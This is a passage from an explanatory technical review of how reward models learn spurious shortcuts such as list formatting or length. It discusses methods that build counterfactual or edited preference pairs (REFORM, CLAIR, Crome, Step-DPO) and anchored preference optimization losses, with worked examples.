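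If a reward model gives too much credit for lists, this search should find crossed pairs, in which one response has the right date without a list and the other has a wrong date with one. These pairs separate the date from the list. The responses may differ in many other ways, but the reward model currently prefers the wrong one, so training has to change the reason for that preference.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They kept a good variant only if it scored below the original rejected response, and a bad variant only if it scored above the original chosen one. They added the corrected pairs to the dataset and trained a reward model from scratch. On HH-RLHF, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for RRM.

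REFORM was tested on responses that were made wordier or had their harmful words repeated, misspelled or put in capitals. On average, its models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models or RRM, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, respectively.

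The labels are reliably correct only if the two policies behave as intended. If the policy that should write good responses has learned the same shortcut as the reward model, some of its responses will be bad, and REFORM will train the reward model to prefer them. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the variants were still good or bad as intended, and they suggest that developers could have people label the variants. They also note that the search finds failures without explaining them and can't find every failure.

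### Traces of the editing model

In every CLAIR pair, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo revised it to produce the chosen one. Any habit of GPT-4 Turbo's that shows up in its revisions, such as a favourite phrase, is therefore associated with the chosen responses throughout the dataset. Removing revisions that greatly change the length addresses only one such habit.

GPT-4 Turbo's habits alone can't explain CLAIR's gain. They should have been at least as prominent in the pairs where the model wrote the whole chosen response, and those pairs worked much worse. They may have caused some of the harm there, by giving Llama an easy way to lower the loss without improving its answers.

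Step-DPO avoids this problem by taking both steps from the policy. When Lai and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the wrong steps instead, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points on MATH, compared with 1.0 when it supplied its own correct steps. They attribute the smaller gain to the low probability the policy gives GPT-4's wording, which makes the corrections harder to learn. The policy may also have learned some of that wording instead of the correction. The gap is only about 35 problems out of 5,000, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

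Crome has a partial safeguard because it edits in both directions. The edited answer wins if the model improved it and loses if the model made it worse. With equal numbers of each, signs of editing alone would not predict the label. But improved answers might usually be longer than the originals and damaged ones shorter, so length could still predict the label. Neutral pairs help because they repeat the same two answers under an unrelated question, with a tie label.

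Another option is to edit both responses in a pair. Srivastava and colleagues mention RATE, a method that measures the effect of an attribute by comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea to test reward models for bias, but developers could use it to build training pairs.

### Who decides what should count

Building a pair requires choosing how its two responses will differ. For CLAIR, the developers chose clarity, correctness and engagement, and GPT-4 Turbo interpreted these for each answer. For Crome, a language model selects the relevant attributes. The resulting labels reflect these choices, even if no rater ever compared the two responses.

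Building pairs that differ in one chosen respect is easiest to defend when the criterion can be checked, as with the answer to a maths problem. It is harder to defend for qualities such as tact or a good plot, which have no known answer. Even in maths, finding the first wrong step takes judgment.

Treating an attribute as irrelevant can also be a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked lists about as much as reward models did. If lists make answers easier to read, labelling pairs as ties despite a difference in formatting teaches the reward model to ignore something people value.

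Crome's slightly lower accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs could mean that the dataset's labels reward incidental features Crome has learned to ignore, or that Crome is ignoring something that deserves credit. A test on the same kind of labels can't distinguish these possibilities, so developers would need people to judge new pairs in which only the disputed feature changes.

### Losses for closely matched pairs

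Even a well-designed pair can train a policy badly. On the June version of MixEval-Hard, DPO training raised the score by only 0.55 points with CLAIR pairs, but by 4.00 with ordinary pairs of Llama responses. On the August version, it raised the score by about 5 points with each. A developer who switched to CLAIR pairs and kept using DPO might therefore have seen no benefit.

DPO constrains only the margin, which leaves room for likelihood displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed a family of losses called anchored preference optimization (APO), which also specify whether each response should become more or less probable. Write s_w and s_l for the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Two of the losses are

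APO-zero: −sigmoid(s_w) + sigmoid(s_l)

APO-down: sigmoid(s_w) − sigmoid(s_w − s_l)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen response is better than the policy's usual output. APO-down lowers the probability of both, and of the rejected one more, which suits a policy whose usual output is already better than either response. On CLAIR pairs, APO-zero produced the 7.65-point gain, while APO-down made the model worse.

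APO-zero doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable, because training on one response still affects the other. Its push on each response is proportional to sigmoid(s)(1 − sigmoid(s)), which is 0.25 at a score of 0 and shrinks as the score moves away from 0. At the start, the two pushes are equal and opposite, as in DPO. So in the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, the chosen response still becomes less probable at first.

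Suppose the scores have dropped to −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The pushes are now 0.197 and 0.045, so the chosen response changes in proportion to 0.197 × 4 − 0.045 × 5, or 0.56, and rises again. But the correction can come late. At β = 0.1, the value D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, a score of −1 means the response has already become about 22,000 times less probable.

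APO-down did worst on CLAIR pairs but best on CH-Wang and colleagues' edits, probably because Llama wrote those edits itself and the chosen responses were no better than what it could already write. The right loss depends on how closely the two responses match, who wrote the chosen one, and how good the policy already is.
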